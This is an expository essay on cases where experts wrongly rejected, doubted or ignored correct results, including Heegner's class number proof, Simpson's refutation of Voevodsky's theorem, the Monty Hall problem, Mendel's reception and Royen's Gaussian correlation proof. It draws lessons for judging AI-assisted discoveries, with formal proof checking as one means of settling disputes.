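# When experts fail to recognize correct results: cases from mathematics, science and games, and what they mean for checking AI discoveries

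## What counts as failing to recognize a correct result?

In 1952 Kurt Heegner published a proof that answered a question Carl Friedrich Gauss had raised in 1801. Experts believed for more than a decade that the proof failed, but it was essentially correct. Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, calls the common objection at the time "absolutely false".

Experts fail to recognize a correct new result when it is presented to them and they judge it wrong, doubt it for years, or never look at it. This happens in mathematics, in the natural sciences, and in games such as chess and Go. The best-known cases are mostly told as stories about a lone genius and a blind establishment, which group together mistakes that have little in common. Distinguishing these mistakes matters more now because AI systems produce many discoveries and people still do much of the work of deciding which ones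 are right.

### Three errors and a test

A false rejection occurs when someone examines a correct result and judges it to be wrong. A false acceptance occurs when someone examines a wrong result and judges it to be correct. Neglect occurs when the people who could have examined a correct result set it aside without judging its content. Neglect and rejection can look alike from outside. For example, an editor who returns a manuscript with a note that claims of this kind nearly always fail may seem to have judged the proof, but has only judged the class of claims it belongs to.

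Slow adoption does not count as failing to recognize a correct result. Hospitals can take many years to introduce a treatment whose benefit nobody disputes, because equipment costs money and staff need training. Withholding judgement while checking a result does not count either. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old question about three-dimensional shapes, in 2002 and 2003. Mathematicians spent years reading it and accepted it only after several teams had written long accounts that filled in his arguments, as the forensic psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of how mathematicians come to accept proofs.

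A case counts as a failure to recognize a correct result only if competent people had a correct result in front of them and either judged it wrong or declined to examine it. Later evidence must also have shown that the result was correct, without relying on the disputed judgement.

This excludes lucky guesses. Pierre de Fermat stated many theorems without proof in letters and in the margins of a book, and the most famous, Fermat's Last Theorem, was not proved until the 1990s. A reader in 1670 who had only the marginal note to go on was right to doubt the theorem, even though it is true, because Fermat had left no proof to examine.

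### What settles a dispute

An independent settlement is a later proof, measurement, game outcome or computation that shows who was right without relying on the disputed judgement. Without one, we know only that earlier and later experts disagreed, and the later experts could be wrong.

In mathematics, a completed proof, preferably one that reaches the theorem by a different route, settles whether a result was correct. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can now settle it too. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as about seventeen million lines of Lean written with the AI model Claude. The four-page note that came with it did not contain the argument. Within a day, Fukui reports, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their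 own machines and several independently written checkers had accepted it, so the theorem was certain before anyone had written the proof out for human readers. People still had to judge whether the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but this was easy because experts had written and vetted that statement years earlier.

Some disputes are still unsettled. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap that they thought no small change could repair. Mochizuki rejected their reading, and a journal published his papers in 2021, but the wider community was not persuaded. Nobody has formalised the argument. Until someone formalises it, or repairs or refutes it in a way both sides can check, the case counts as neither a false rejection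 nor a justified doubt.

In the sciences, new measurements settle disputes, but less conclusively. Rerunning an analysis with a program does not show whether the instrument measured what the experimenters said it did, so one measurement rarely ends an argument, and replication by other people matters a great deal. Games are simpler because the rules determine who has won. If experts call a move a blunder, players can test the move in games. A single win is weak evidence, since the opponent may have gone wrong later. A long run of games is stronger evidence, and exhaustive computation settles the question. Chess databases give the outcome under perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces.

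### Referees and gaps

Most mathematical cases involve a referee, an expert whom a journal asks to judge a submitted paper. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, along with more than a hundred referee reports and other letters. A paper often has only one referee, and referees typically know who wrote it. At the most prestigious journals, the editor first asks several experts for a quick opinion on whether the result matters, and asks someone to check the proof only if those opinions are favourable, so a correct paper can be rejected before anyone has read the proof. Greiffenhagen's companion article, *Judging importance before checking correctness* (2024), covers this practice.

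Those who do read it seldom check it line by line. They concentrate on the key places, where they expect errors, and on passages that look suspicious. They also consider the author's record. Greiffenhagen cites a survey of 13 editors in which only half expected a referee to check every detail. The editors he interviewed knew that mistakes get through, but still valued refereeing because it "adds a bit of certainty".

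Referees rarely find a plain mistake. More often they reach a passage they cannot follow and report a gap, meaning a step that is missing or insufficiently justified, whether or not anyone can fill it. Authors leave some gaps deliberately, omitting routine steps because a complete proof would be too long to take in. But a step that is routine for one mathematician may take another a week to work out, and real errors also occur in these gaps. When a referee asks about a gap, authors often manage to fill it, though occasionally they withdraw the paper.

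Fukui describes a failed proof that no three-by-three magic square, a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum, can consist of nine different square numbers. The proof relied on certain expressions not being perfect squares as polynomials, and wrongly concluded that they could never take a square value. The polynomial t² + 1, for example, is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. The journal's reviewer had not found this mistake, but rejected the paper because claimed proofs of this problem almost always hide a subtle one. The reviewer advised Fukui to write the argument out in Lean, and doing so revealed the gap. Fukui calls the reviewer's judgement a forecast, not a finding. The proof did contain a mistake, as the reviewer predicted, but the claim about magic squares may still be true.

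Many disputes are about whether the argument for a result was adequate, and a result can be correct even when the argument for it is not. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours suffice for any map. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890, and no valid proof appeared until 1976. Those who trusted Kempe believed a true theorem because of a bad argument, and Heawood was right to reject that argument. Similarly, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. He was right that the theorem was true, but Nick Katz's questions during refereeing exposed a gap in the proof that took Wiles and Richard Taylor a year to repair.

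Philosophers disagree about what makes a mathematical argument adequate. On the Standard View, an ordinary written proof is correct if mathematicians could, with enough work, translate it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, object that this view misses what proofs are for, since a correct proof of a dull statement may teach nobody anything and some incorrect proofs have been exceptionally valuable. Their objection is about value, so formal checking can still settle who was right. It does mean that an expert who calls a correct proof pointless has not falsely rejected it.

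A terse proof that another expert could complete with effort is harder to classify. Heegner's proof in *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952) was of this kind, which is why S. J. Patterson, re-reviewing the paper almost sixty years later, could find some of the early scepticism justified and some not. It helps to establish exactly what the doubters of such a proof said, because a later proof of the theorem refutes "this is false" but not "this does not prove it" or "I cannot follow this".

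### Mendel, a weak case

Gregor Mendel, the friar whose pea crosses became the foundation of genetics, fits the test poorly, though many people would offer him as their first example. Between 1856 and 1863 he crossed pea varieties that differed in sharply defined traits, such as round or angular seeds, and counted the descendants. Among every four offspring of a hybrid, on average, one bred true for one parent's form, one for the other's, and two were hybrids again. He inferred that whatever determines the two forms separates, unmixed, when the plant makes its pollen and egg cells. He lectured on this in Brünn, now Brno, in 1865, published in 1866, and sent the paper to institutions and botanists across Europe. According to *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth*, only one recipient made any notable response. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak announced matching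 results from their own crosses.

The result was correct, and the question was eventually settled. But most botanists of the time had never heard of the paper, so it is too strong even to say they neglected it.

The man who responded was Carl Nägeli, professor of botany in Munich and a leading authority on plant hybrids. Mendel's side of the correspondence, available in English in Mendel, De Vries and colleagues' *The Birth of Genetics* (1950), records two of Nägeli's objections. He thought the ratios were merely empirical, and he questioned whether a plant descended from a hybrid could breed true. He went further in his private notes, quoted in Van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis's *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement* (2018). There he predicted that the supposedly constant forms would sooner or later vary again, because a plant bred out of a hybrid could not lose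 the other parent's element. This was a definite claim about the content of Mendel's work, and it was wrong, which makes it the nearest thing to a false rejection in the whole affair. But Nägeli also called for further tests in the same notes, and he asked Mendel for seeds, which Mendel sent in labelled packets with instructions for an experiment.

Mielewczik, Moll-Mielewczik and colleagues (2022), in *Some Oddities on the Early Origins and Inspirations of Mendel's Experiments*, found that the botanist Johann Nepomuk Bayer cited Mendel's paper in 1869, in a single sentence saying that people who claim to tell from a hybrid which parent plant dominated deserve "the greatest mistrust". They interpret this as an attack on Mendel's concept of dominant and recessive traits, but it does not address the ratios. Wilhelm Focke, whose 1881 book on plant hybrids later helped lead people back to Mendel,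 mentioned the constant numerical relations and thought the crosses were much like some that Thomas Knight had made decades earlier. He did not dispute Mendel's results, but apparently saw little new in them.

### Why doubters look worse in hindsight

Mendel thought Nägeli's doubts were reasonable. He wrote that the professor's "mistrustful caution" did not surprise him, and added, "I would not do otherwise in a similar case." He knew that his results fitted badly with the science of the day and that publishing a single isolated experiment was risky. He had hoped his lectures would prompt someone to repeat the work, but as far as he knew nobody did. Nägeli was therefore judging one unreplicated study by a schoolteacher. Biologists did not discover meiosis, the cell division that separates Mendel's hereditary elements, until more than twenty years later. Most of Nägeli's letters are lost,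 so we know his views mainly from Mendel's replies.

Later writers also wrongly blamed Nägeli for pushing Mendel into wasting years on hawkweeds, plants that mostly produce seeds without fertilization and so could never show the pea ratios. Van Dijk and Ellis (2016), in *The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics*, point out that Mendel had made hawkweed crosses by the summer of 1866, months before he first wrote to Nägeli in Munich. They argue that he chose the plants because he expected hybrids that would breed true.

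Hindsight affects how we read the original paper as well as how we judge the people who doubted it. *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity* (Müller-Wille, 2018) shows that the rediscoverers of 1900 disagreed about what Mendel had found. De Vries read two laws in the paper, while Correns read one and denied that Mendel had endorsed the other. The statistician R. A. Fisher concluded in 1936 that each generation had perhaps found in the paper only what it expected to find. Historians still argue over whether Mendel was mainly after the rules of inheritance or wanted to know if crossing could create new species. If readers who had the answer could not agree on what the paper showed, it is harder to fault a reader in 1867 for missing it.

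An expert sees a new claim as one of many like it, so it is sensible to start from the base rate, the share of all claims of that kind that are correct. For amateur proofs of famous conjectures, the base rate is very low. Collections of famous errors leave out the thousands of times the same doubt was sound, so later readers see only the claim that turned out to be right. If Fukui's magic-square proof had been correct, people would now quote the reviewer's letter as an example of a closed mind, even though its words and reasoning would have been the same.

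## How can experts examine a correct argument and judge it wrong?

A low base rate of correct claims can justify doubting a new one before reading it. But experts examining correct results have also misstated what the argument contains or got a short calculation wrong, and a low base rate justifies neither mistake. In a few cases, we know a good deal about why they made these mistakes.

### Heegner and the class number one problem

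Every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. This can fail in larger number systems. Take the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. In this system

6 = 2 · 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5),

and none of the four factors breaks down any further. To see why, give each number a + b√−5 a size, its norm, equal to a² + 5b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms. The four factors have norms 4, 9, 6 and 6, so a proper factor of any of them would need norm 2 or 3, and a² + 5b² never takes either value. The number 6 therefore has two different factorizations.

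The class number measures how far unique factorization fails. Number theorists restore unique factorization by factoring ideals, which are sets of numbers closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the system. Two ideals belong to the same class if multiplying each by a suitable number gives the same ideal, and the class number is the number of classes. Numbers factor uniquely when the class number is 1, but for the system with √−5 it is 2.

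Gauss's question, in its modern form, is which of the systems built from √−d have class number one. Nine were known, with d = 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. In 1934, Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that at most one more could exist, but their method gave no limit on how large its d might be, so no search could rule it out. Harold Stark, who worked on the problem as a doctoral student, eventually showed that a tenth case would need a d about ten million digits long. In 1952, Heegner claimed to have proved that there is no tenth case.

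His proof starts from the modular function j, which nineteenth-century mathematicians had studied closely. At a complex number built from √−d, the value of j is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients whose degree equals the class number. If the class number is one, the value is therefore a whole number, such as 8000 at √−2. Heinrich Weber had shown in his textbook *Algebra* that, when 3 does not divide d, the cube root of the value is a whole number too.

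Heegner then brought in further functions built from j. He claimed that in the hard case, where d leaves remainder 3 on division by 8, they also take whole-number values, and that these values give a solution of the equation

y² = 2x(x³ + 1).

Every system with class number one in the hard case must therefore correspond to a whole-number solution of this equation, and there are only six solutions. Each solution gives a value of j whose cube root is −4t(t³ + 4), where t = 2(x² + y).

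| x | y | t | Cube root of j | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −32 | 11 |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | −96 | 19 |
| 2 | −6 | −4 | −960 | 43 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | −5,280 | 67 |
| 2 | 6 | 20 | −640,320 | 163 |

Short arguments about norms, much like the one for √−5, rule out all remaining values of d except 1, 2 and 7, which brings the total to nine.

The delicate step is the claim that x and y are whole numbers. Heegner asserted it with hardly any argument, apparently because he thought it routine. In his 2011 review of *Diophantine analysis and modular forms*, S. J. Patterson calls the functions involved "not at all easy to handle" and says they are the main obstacle for readers.

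### How a rumour replaced reading

The first published reaction was a cautious 1954 review of the paper by Bruno Schoeneberg. He stated the theorem correctly but said he found the proofs unintelligible in several places, which was presumably a true account of his own difficulty in following them. Patterson thinks that neither Schoeneberg nor Morgan Ward, who reviewed the paper for an American journal, tried hard to follow the details. Sarvadaman Chowla mentioned Heegner's work in a Princeton seminar in 1957–58 but did not go into detail.

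At some point number theorists commonly began to make a more specific objection, that Heegner had relied on an unproved conjecture of Weber's. The conjecture was that a certain modular function takes values in a smaller number system than one would expect. Stark came across Heegner's paper in 1963 while working on his thesis. That same year, participants at a conference in Boulder, Colorado, reaffirmed the view that Heegner was wrong. Stark was not there, but he believes he got his 1964 doctorate because of their verdict, since his thesis dealt with a problem that Heegner had already solved.

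The charge was false. Heegner did use Weber's conjecture, but in parts of the paper that have nothing to do with class numbers. Anyone could have found this out by tracing where he used it. Stark, who published an outline of what the proof really involves in 1967, believes he was the first to do so. Bryan Birch later proved the conjecture.

Birch (2004), in *Heegner Points*, offers a reason why nobody had looked. Weber's *Algebra* was the best account of the subject, but modular functions were so unfashionable that for half a century most mathematicians barely knew the theory existed. By 1952, Birch writes, nobody was left who knew the book well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done. Heegner's style, which Birch calls "amateurish and rather mystical", did not encourage anyone to learn.

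Birch, a strong number theorist, needed between one and two years to recover the lost knowledge. He first saw Heegner's paper in 1966, after people had told him it was wrong. As far as he could tell, it followed from results in Weber, but he had to read Weber first, in a language he did not read well. By the end of 1967 he was satisfied that Heegner was right. The work involved gave most people a good reason not to try, and to say "I don't know", but it does not explain why others were so confident that the proof was wrong.

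Patterson is more sympathetic to the doubters. Heegner was the first to solve an open problem using the full strength of complex multiplication, the part of the theory that describes the values of j at points like √−d. Earlier mathematicians had used less of it or had been able to check their conclusions in other ways. The literature also contained mistakes, so an expert in 1952 had reason to ask whether Weber's theorems were reliable. But only a small group in Germany could have answered that question, chiefly Max Deuring, Carl Ludwig Siegel, and Helmut Hasse and his students, and they commented on the proof only after 1966.

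Heegner's position probably mattered too. He was a radio engineer who had written his doctoral thesis on transmitters and sold patents to Telefunken. Schappacher (2008), in *Haben Laien heute in der Mathematik eine Chance?*, a lecture on whether amateurs still have a chance in mathematics, recounts that Heegner sent Hasse a manuscript for a leading journal in 1929. Hasse asked for a revision, disliked the new version and declined to publish it, and Heegner protested. The paper appeared in 1932 only after another mathematician, Erich Bessel-Hagen, had spent Christmas in Berlin working on it with him. People who might have checked the 1952 proof therefore had some reason to expect a Heegner manuscript to be hard work. They may not have known much else about him. Birch says he held a lowly post at a school in East Berlin, whereas Patterson, in *The life of Kurt Heegner*, calls him a private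 scholar and remarks that, for lack of facts, "some very imaginative stories circulated about him".

### Who vindicated Heegner?

Alan Baker and Stark each solved the class number one problem in 1966, which confirmed that Heegner's theorem was true. Baker's method, which uses estimates for sums of logarithms, has nothing in common with Heegner's. Stark rejects the common claim that his own proof is the same as Heegner's. The two papers arrive at the same equations, he writes, "but I invite anybody to read both papers" and then say that they give the same proof. Patterson's description supports him. In it, Stark used no modular functions explicitly and built what he needed from a classical formula of Kronecker's, which he could prove from scratch. He therefore did not have to rely on the parts of the literature that worried people about Heegner's proof.

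Several people now went back to the 1952 paper to check Heegner's argument. Birch, Deuring and Stark each showed that a fairly simple argument about number fields supplies the missing justification for the whole-number values, without analysing Heegner's awkward functions. Curt Meyer published a fuller analysis in 1970. Heegner had died early in 1965, about a year before anyone took up his proof in earnest, and Schappacher observes that his colleagues studied it only once another mathematician had solved the problem. Number theorists now share the credit. *The Heegner–Stark theorem and Stark–Heegner points* (Caeiro and Darmon, 2025) attributes the result to Heegner, Baker and Stark.

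Heegner's wrongly rejected paper also proved new results about congruent numbers, the whole numbers that are areas of right-angled triangles with rational sides. Birch says this part was clearly correct, yet nobody noticed that it contained the beginnings of a valuable method. Number theorists now use the special points he constructed, called Heegner points, throughout the study of elliptic curves.

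### Voevodsky and the missing mistake

Vladimir Voevodsky had none of Heegner's disadvantages. He won the Fields Medal in 2002 and worked at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Yet he failed to recognize a correct refutation of one of his own theorems.

The theorem concerned Alexander Grothendieck's idea for describing shapes algebraically. A space has points, paths between points, deformations of one path into another, deformations of those deformations, and so on without end. The paths and deformations can be composed and reversed, and together with the points they form a structure called an ∞-groupoid. Grothendieck proposed that ∞-groupoids capture everything about a space that survives continuous stretching and bending, which topologists call its homotopy type.

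The difficulty is choosing how strictly the rules of composition should hold. In a strict ∞-groupoid they hold as exact equations, which makes calculation much easier. Mikhail Kapranov and Voevodsky announced in 1990, and argued at length in 1991, that strict ∞-groupoids can represent every homotopy type if one relaxes the rule for inverses. In October 1998, Simpson argued in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* that they cannot represent even the homotopy type of the ordinary sphere.

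His starting point was a standard calculation. Fix a point and consider the path that never leaves it. Let a and b be two deformations that begin and end with this motionless path. On a sphere, for instance, one can sweep a loop of string out from a point, over the whole surface and back to the point. There are two ways to compose a and b: side by side, written a ∗ b, or one after the other, written a · b. In a strict structure these obey an exchange rule,

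(a ∗ b) · (c ∗ d) = (a · c) ∗ (b · d).

Now let e be the deformation that does nothing. Inserting it in two different places gives

a · b = (a ∗ e) · (e ∗ b) = (a · e) ∗ (e · b) = a ∗ b,

a · b = (e ∗ a) · (b ∗ e) = (e · b) ∗ (a · e) = b ∗ a.

In a strict structure, a ∗ b and b ∗ a are therefore exactly equal. In a real space they are only equivalent, meaning that one can turn the first into the second by sliding a around b. One can slide it either way round, and on a sphere the difference between the two ways is part of the homotopy type. A strict structure has only an equation in place of the sliding, so it cannot record this difference and cannot represent the sphere's homotopy type.

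Simpson himself said that none of this was new. Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins had proved a similar negative result for structures with exact inverses, and Clemens Berger had proved one for the usual way of turning such a structure into a space. But Kapranov and Voevodsky had relaxed the inverses and used their own construction, so neither result directly contradicted them. Simpson covered their case by proving that no construction can produce the sphere if it preserves a few basic invariants of the space, called homotopy groups.

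Simpson concluded that if two of the 1991 paper's propositions were true, its main corollary was false. nLab's *Simpson's conjecture* notes that the construction may still reach every space, but without preserving the homotopy groups in the obvious way. In that case, one of the two propositions would be wrong. If Simpson's argument was right, the paper contained a false statement somewhere, but he could not say which step had produced it.

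### Why Voevodsky was not persuaded

Voevodsky (2014) explained his reasons in *Univalent Foundations*, the slides of a lecture in Princeton. He and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and "had convinced each other that it did not apply". He was sure they were right until the autumn of 2013.

The slides do not identify the earlier criticism. It may well have been the theorem of Brown and Higgins, since the 1991 paper pointed out that this theorem covered only exact inverses. If so, the two authors had been right to dismiss it, and Voevodsky's mistake was to dismiss a stronger argument because it looked like the old one. Someone who has checked an objection and found it harmless is reluctant to check it again when it comes back in a slightly different form.

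He also pointed out that Simpson claimed a counterexample but could not show where the proof failed, so it was unclear which of the two papers contained the error. In 2005, *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, by a writer working on Simpson's own ideas, also treated the question as unresolved. The 1991 proof gave few details in an area notorious for intricate combinatorics, which made searching for the faulty step unattractive.

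The last reason was that both authors had strong reputations by 1998. According to Voevodsky, other researchers had doubts after Simpson's paper and stopped using the theorem, "but no one came forward and challenged us on it". The case is narrower than Heegner's because there is no sign that topologists in general rejected Simpson's argument. Voevodsky did reject it, and he was one of the two people best placed to judge it and had the most to lose if it was correct.

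Voevodsky knew by then that checking by reputation could be unreliable. In 1999–2000 he lectured on another of his papers, with Pierre Deligne taking notes and checking each step, and discovered that a key lemma was wrong. Several groups had studied that paper in seminars since 1993 without noticing the error. The discovery frightened him and was one of the reasons he turned to proof assistants. Even so, he continued to believe the 1991 theorem for more than a decade.

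*On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) gave a second argument for Simpson's conclusion. It showed that relaxing the inverses does not help in dimension three for spaces in which every loop shrinks to a point, so the relaxed structures fail to represent the sphere, just as the stricter ones do. Voevodsky did not change his mind until 2013. "It is plainly wrong," he said of the theorem, as quoted in *Nautilus* magazine's *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*. He and Kapranov had proved the assertion in all the difficult cases but had never bothered to check the simple one, where it failed. His publication list, in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications*, now carries a warning beside both versions of the theorem.

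*Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) reported that mathematicians largely accepted Simpson's result but still did not know where the original proof broke down. In *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, Hadzihasanovic (2020) located the fault 22 years after Simpson's paper. It was in the proof of Lemma 3.4, as others had suspected. One sentence there asserts that a series of elementary moves always leads from one diagram to another, and Hadzihasanovic gave an example where no such series exists. He also proved a version of the first half of the 1991 paper, so part of what Voevodsky had defended was sound.

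### The Monty Hall problem

The correct arguments in both cases were hard. But the Monty Hall problem, named after the host of an American game show, takes a minute to solve, and experts still got it wrong.

In September 1990 Marilyn vos Savant printed a reader's puzzle in her question-and-answer column in *Parade* magazine. A contestant chooses one of three doors. Behind one is a car, and behind each of the others is a goat. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors and reveals a goat. He then offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining closed door. Vos Savant said the contestant should switch, because switching wins two times in three.

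Suppose the contestant picks door 1. The car is equally likely to be behind any of the three doors.

| Car is behind | Host opens | Staying with door 1 | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or door 3 | Wins | Loses |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | Loses | Wins |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | Loses | Wins |

Staying wins only if the first choice was right, which happens in one of the three equally likely cases, so switching wins in the other two.

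Vos Savant estimated that about 10,000 people wrote to her, nearly a thousand of them with doctorates, as John Tierney reported in the *New York Times* in July 1991. Most told her she was wrong. In a later column she reported that 92 per cent of the letters from the general public disagreed with her, as did 65 per cent of the letters from universities. People who agreed with the column had less reason to write, so we cannot infer from these figures what share of all academics would have wrongly rejected her answer.

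Some of the letters were scornful. Robert Sachs, a mathematician at George Mason University, began his with "You blew it!" and argued that once the host has revealed a losing door, nothing makes either of the other two more likely to win, so each has probability 1/2. Several correspondents complained about the state of mathematical education. Sachs later wrote again to apologise.

Vos Savant answered with the table of cases, then asked schoolteachers to have their classes play the game and count the results. This gave her critics, who did not respect her authority, evidence that did not depend on it. Many of the classes wrote back that switching had won about twice as often as staying.

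### Paul Erdős and the simulation

Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century and an expert on probability, made the same mistake. Paul Hoffman tells the story in his 1998 biography of Erdős, based on the account of Erdős's friend Andrew Vázsonyi. When Vázsonyi mentioned the problem and its answer, Erdős said that switching could make no difference. Vázsonyi drew a decision tree, the standard tool for such problems, but this did not convince Erdős. Vázsonyi then ran a computer simulation in which switching won about twice as often as staying, and Erdős conceded that the answer was 2/3.

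He complained, however, that Vázsonyi had still not given him the reason. Ronald Graham, another mathematician and close friend, later gave him an explanation that he accepted.

Erdős was shown a proof before he saw the simulation. A decision tree for this problem is a complete argument, as rigorous as anything in his own papers and much shorter. He could presumably follow each branch, but he could not believe the result because the rival argument seemed just as good. It says that two doors remain and nothing distinguishes them, so each has an even chance. When a short proof contradicts a strong intuition, an expert who has learned to trust that intuition may reasonably suspect a trick in the proof. Here the intuition was wrong because the two doors do differ: the host could have opened one of them but was never allowed to open the other.

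### Was the question unclear?

Some mathematicians have defended the critics by pointing out, correctly, that the column never fully stated the host's rule. The puzzle described a host who knew where the car was and who opened a door with a goat behind it on this occasion. It did not specify that he always does so or that he always offers the switch, and the answer depends on both.

The critics are right if the host has forgotten where the car is, opens one of the other two doors at random, and happens to reveal a goat. Suppose the contestant chose door 1 and the host opened door 3. The probability that the car was behind door 1 and the host picked door 3 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The probability that the car was behind door 2 and the host picked door 3 is also 1/6. These are the only possibilities left, so each door has an even chance. If the host instead offers the switch only to contestants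 who have already found the car, switching always loses. The real Monty Hall told Tierney that he had not been obliged to offer anyone anything.

Even when the host always reveals a goat and always offers the switch, the chance of winning by switching can depend on which door he opens. Suppose the player picks door 1. If the car is there, the host can open door 2 or door 3, and he might prefer one of them. Let q be the probability that he then opens door 3. Once he has opened door 3, switching wins with probability 1/(1 + q), which is 2/3 if he chooses evenly and ranges from 1/2 to 1 otherwise. The statisticians J. P. Morgan, N. R. Chaganty, R. C. Dahiya and M. J. Doviak published this analysis in 1991 and criticised vos Savant for overlooking it. But switching is never worse than staying under this rule, so her advice holds whichever door the host prefers, and her figure of 2/3 is right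 as an average over the whole game.

The ambiguity does little to excuse most of the people who wrote in. Critics like Sachs did not object that the rule was missing. They accepted the game as vos Savant understood it and asserted that the answer was 1/2. Erdős was not assuming a forgetful host either, because a simulation with a knowledgeable host would not then have persuaded him. But the ambiguity does explain why the wrong answer feels so solid. It is the right answer to a very similar problem, in which the host has forgotten where the car is, and a reader who does not ask how the host chose his door will confuse the two.

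### What each kind of error needed

These failures had different causes, and fixing one would have done little to fix another. Heegner's critics lacked background knowledge, which they could have gained by reading more, as Birch did. The rumour about Weber's conjecture did more damage than this ignorance because it removed the motive to read. Few people will spend a year learning an obsolete theory to follow a proof that everyone says is broken. The claim that Heegner relied on an unproved conjecture also sounded as if it came from someone who had checked the proof, so each person who heard it could assume that someone had.

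Voevodsky had the knowledge he needed. He had also examined an objection before Simpson raised his, but he let his earlier verdict stand. Telling him to read more carefully might not have helped, since according to *Nautilus* he went through the details for years. He needed either a referee with no stake in the theorem or somebody willing to confront him about the false proof, and his reputation made both less likely. Heegner had the opposite problem, because his lack of reputation kept readers away from a correct proof.

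Intuition misled the people who wrote to *Parade*, and neither knowledge nor a second look was enough to correct it. Many reconsidered the two closed doors and still judged the chances even. What worked was playing the game out with three cups and a coin, a test whose outcome did not depend on anyone's judgement. The test was also easy to run, which largely explains why Sachs could recant within months, while Heegner's work on the class number one problem, which could not be tested this way, was accepted only after his death.

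Even a decisive test can leave the error unexplained. The simulation convinced Erdős that he was wrong but did not show him why, and he kept asking for the reason. Simpson's counterexample likewise implied that Voevodsky's proof contained a mistake, without showing where. Mathematicians are right to want an explanation, but the lack of one is not a reason to doubt the result. Simpson's argument was correct whether or not he could find the mistake in the other proof.

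## Why are correct proofs set aside unread?

Bryan Birch needed more than a year of study to judge Heegner's proof, but Thomas Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality is only a few pages long, and a graduate student in statistics could follow it. Royen, a retired German statistician, posted it in August 2014, yet few experts seem to have read it before the end of 2015.

### What Royen proved

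Imagine darts that scatter around the centre of a target in a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, and two shapes drawn around the centre. Both shapes are convex, meaning that they have no dents, and symmetric, meaning that for every point they also contain the point directly opposite. If A is the event that a dart lands in the first shape and B the event that it lands in the second, then

P(A and B) ≥ P(A) · P(B).

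The two sides are equal when the events are independent, so the inequality means that hitting one shape never makes hitting the other less likely. It holds in any number of dimensions.

The problem came from statistics, where Olive Dunn wanted in the late 1950s to bound the chance that several correlated measurements all fall within their expected ranges. Suppose each of two measurements has a 68.3 per cent chance of lying within one standard deviation of its average. Both do so 46.6 per cent of the time if they are independent, and 68.3 per cent of the time if they are perfectly correlated. According to the inequality, the figure is never below 46.6 per cent, whatever the correlation. In *A Great Solution*, Lipton and Regan (2017) trace the general version with convex shapes to a 1972 paper by six statisticians. Loren Pitt proved the two-dimensional case in 1977, but nobody could prove the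 general case in three or more dimensions.

Any symmetric convex shape can be approximated by the overlap of strips, so the proof only needs to consider measurements X₁, …, Xₙ that must each lie within some distance of zero. In *A simple proof of the Gaussian correlation conjecture*, Royen (2014) splits these measurements into two groups, keeps the correlations inside each group fixed, and multiplies those between the groups by a factor τ. The probability that every measurement is in range equals the product on the right side of the inequality when τ = 0, because the groups are then independent, and equals the left side when τ = 1. The inequality follows if this probability never falls as τ rises from 0 to 1, that is, if its derivative is never negative.

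To find the derivative, Royen worked with the squares of the measurements, which follow a gamma distribution. The Laplace transform, a standard way to encode a distribution as a function of new variables λ₁, …, λₙ, then has a simple form:

|I + ΛC(τ)|^(−1/2).

Here C(τ) is the table of variances and covariances, Λ has the λs on its diagonal, and the bars denote a determinant. Expanding the determinant gives products of λs, each multiplied by the determinant of a smaller table taken from C(τ). Each smaller determinant is a constant times factors of the form 1 − μτ², with μ between 0 and 1, so it never grows as τ rises. The derivative of the transform is therefore

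|I + ΛC(τ)|^(−3/2) × (a sum of products of λs with no negative coefficients).

The first factor is the transform of another gamma distribution. Multiplying it by a λ corresponds to differentiating that distribution's density with respect to one variable. Integrating over the permitted ranges undoes the differentiation, leaving only integrals of a probability density, which cannot be negative.

Earlier researchers had come close. Lowther (2017), in *The Gaussian Correlation Inequality*, notes that they had also varied the correlation and tried to show that the derivative was positive, but they had not squared the variables first. Pitt had expected a geometric proof. He told Quanta Magazine, in *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost*, that Royen "had formulas that enabled him to pull off his magic".

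### Who read it

Royen sent the paper to Donald Richards, a statistician at Pennsylvania State University who had worked on the problem for thirty years. "When I looked at it I knew instantly that it was solved," Richards told Quanta Magazine. He notified a few colleagues and helped Royen retype the paper from Microsoft Word into LaTeX, the software mathematicians normally use. Other experts the two men contacted seemed dismissive.

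In 2015 Bo'az Klartag, a mathematician at the Weizmann Institute and Tel Aviv University, received three claimed proofs in one email from a colleague. He checked one, found a mistake, and put the other two, including Royen's, aside for lack of time. This was neglect rather than false rejection, because Klartag never judged Royen's argument. The mistake he found was not evidence against the other two manuscripts, unless they shared an author or a method with the first.

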